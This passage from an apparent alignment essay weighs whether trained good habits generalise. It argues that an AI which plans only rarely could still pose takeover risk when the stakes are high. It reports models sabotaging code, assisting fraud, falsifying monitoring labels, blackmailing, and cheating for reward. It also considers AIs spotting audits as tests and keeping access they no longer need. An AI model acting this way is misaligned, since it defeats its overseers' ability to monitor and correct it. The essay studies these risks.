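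This is encouraging, but it complicates the idea of training good habits. Training an AI to refuse in one kind of scenario carried over poorly to others, while training it to explain what is right carried over well. An AI trained to explain may be safer because it has learned how to judge options, which would help an AI that plans as much as one that acts on habit. A sceptic could also suggest that it has become better at recognising contrived moral tests. The results on the separate audit count somewhat against this, although the AI might have recognised the audit as a test too.

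Good behaviour also has to survive later training. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of training on documents about the constitution lasted through reinforcement learning, but their training environments rewarded harmlessness. They don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat where cheating earns reward. This is a serious gap, because learning rewarded shortcuts is one of the main ways an intuitive system could become dangerous.

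Lindsey is less optimistic, writing in December 2026 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This can be true even if the May results are right, because Lindsey is describing how such efforts usually turn out. The May experiments show that some training carries over to some very different tests, and they include a clear example of training that did not. A method that sometimes works well is useful to developers, but it gives little reason to trust an AI in a situation that nobody has tested.

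Other experiments help explain why the results vary so much:

- Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, gave two models identical alignment training and found that they could end up with different values, depending on documents they had read beforehand. The examples of good behaviour didn't determine what the models learned from them.
- Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied habits that a model had picked up from answers written by another model. For some sets of prompts, removing the examples didn't get rid of the blackmail habit, but replacing the answers with a different model's did. This is a problem for the hope that developers can make a model safe by choosing its data, since they can't always tell which data carry a habit.
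- Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents develop training methods against ten known problems, such as deception. The best methods also worked on a new benchmark and on models up to 4.7 times larger. All ten problems were ones that researchers already knew how to measure, though, which is not true of a habit that appears only in unfamiliar situations.

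Serious failures continue despite this work. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists case studies from 2026 in which models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud and falsified labels used for monitoring AI. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger called most current language models "pretty well aligned" but was still very worried about future ones. It makes sense to hold both views if good habits are reliable mainly in the conditions that produced them.

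### When planning is rare but decisive

Defenders of the planning view can accept nearly all of this and reply that an AI doesn't need to plan often to be dangerous, just as someone who does the accounts out of habit needs to plan only one embezzlement. Suppose an AI plans in only one decision in a thousand, and ten thousand times as much is at stake in those decisions as in the others. Then planned decisions account for

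$$\frac{0.001\times10{,}000}{0.001\times10{,}000+0.999\times1}\approx91\%$$

of everything at stake. A researcher who measured how often the AI planned would call it almost purely intuitive.

The numbers are invented, but there is reason to expect a system that rarely plans to do so when the stakes are high. Habits are least useful in situations that nobody has practised, so a system that can plan has most reason to do so there. A real opportunity to take over would be such a situation. The reply also fits Carlsmith's definition, which doesn't require a system to plan in all circumstances.

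This reply doesn't restore the whole argument. A system that begins to plan still needs some standard for comparing its options. If that standard comes from its prompt and its trained character, the plan may be decent, like the trained Claude model's decision to accept being shut down. A hidden lasting goal would make such planning far more dangerous, but occasional planning doesn't imply such a goal. The reply also doesn't account for preparation, because an AI that first thought about taking power when the chance arrived wouldn't have spent months concealing its intentions or gathering resources. It could still be in a strong position if people had already given it control of important systems, or if its habits had led it to keep access it no longer needed.
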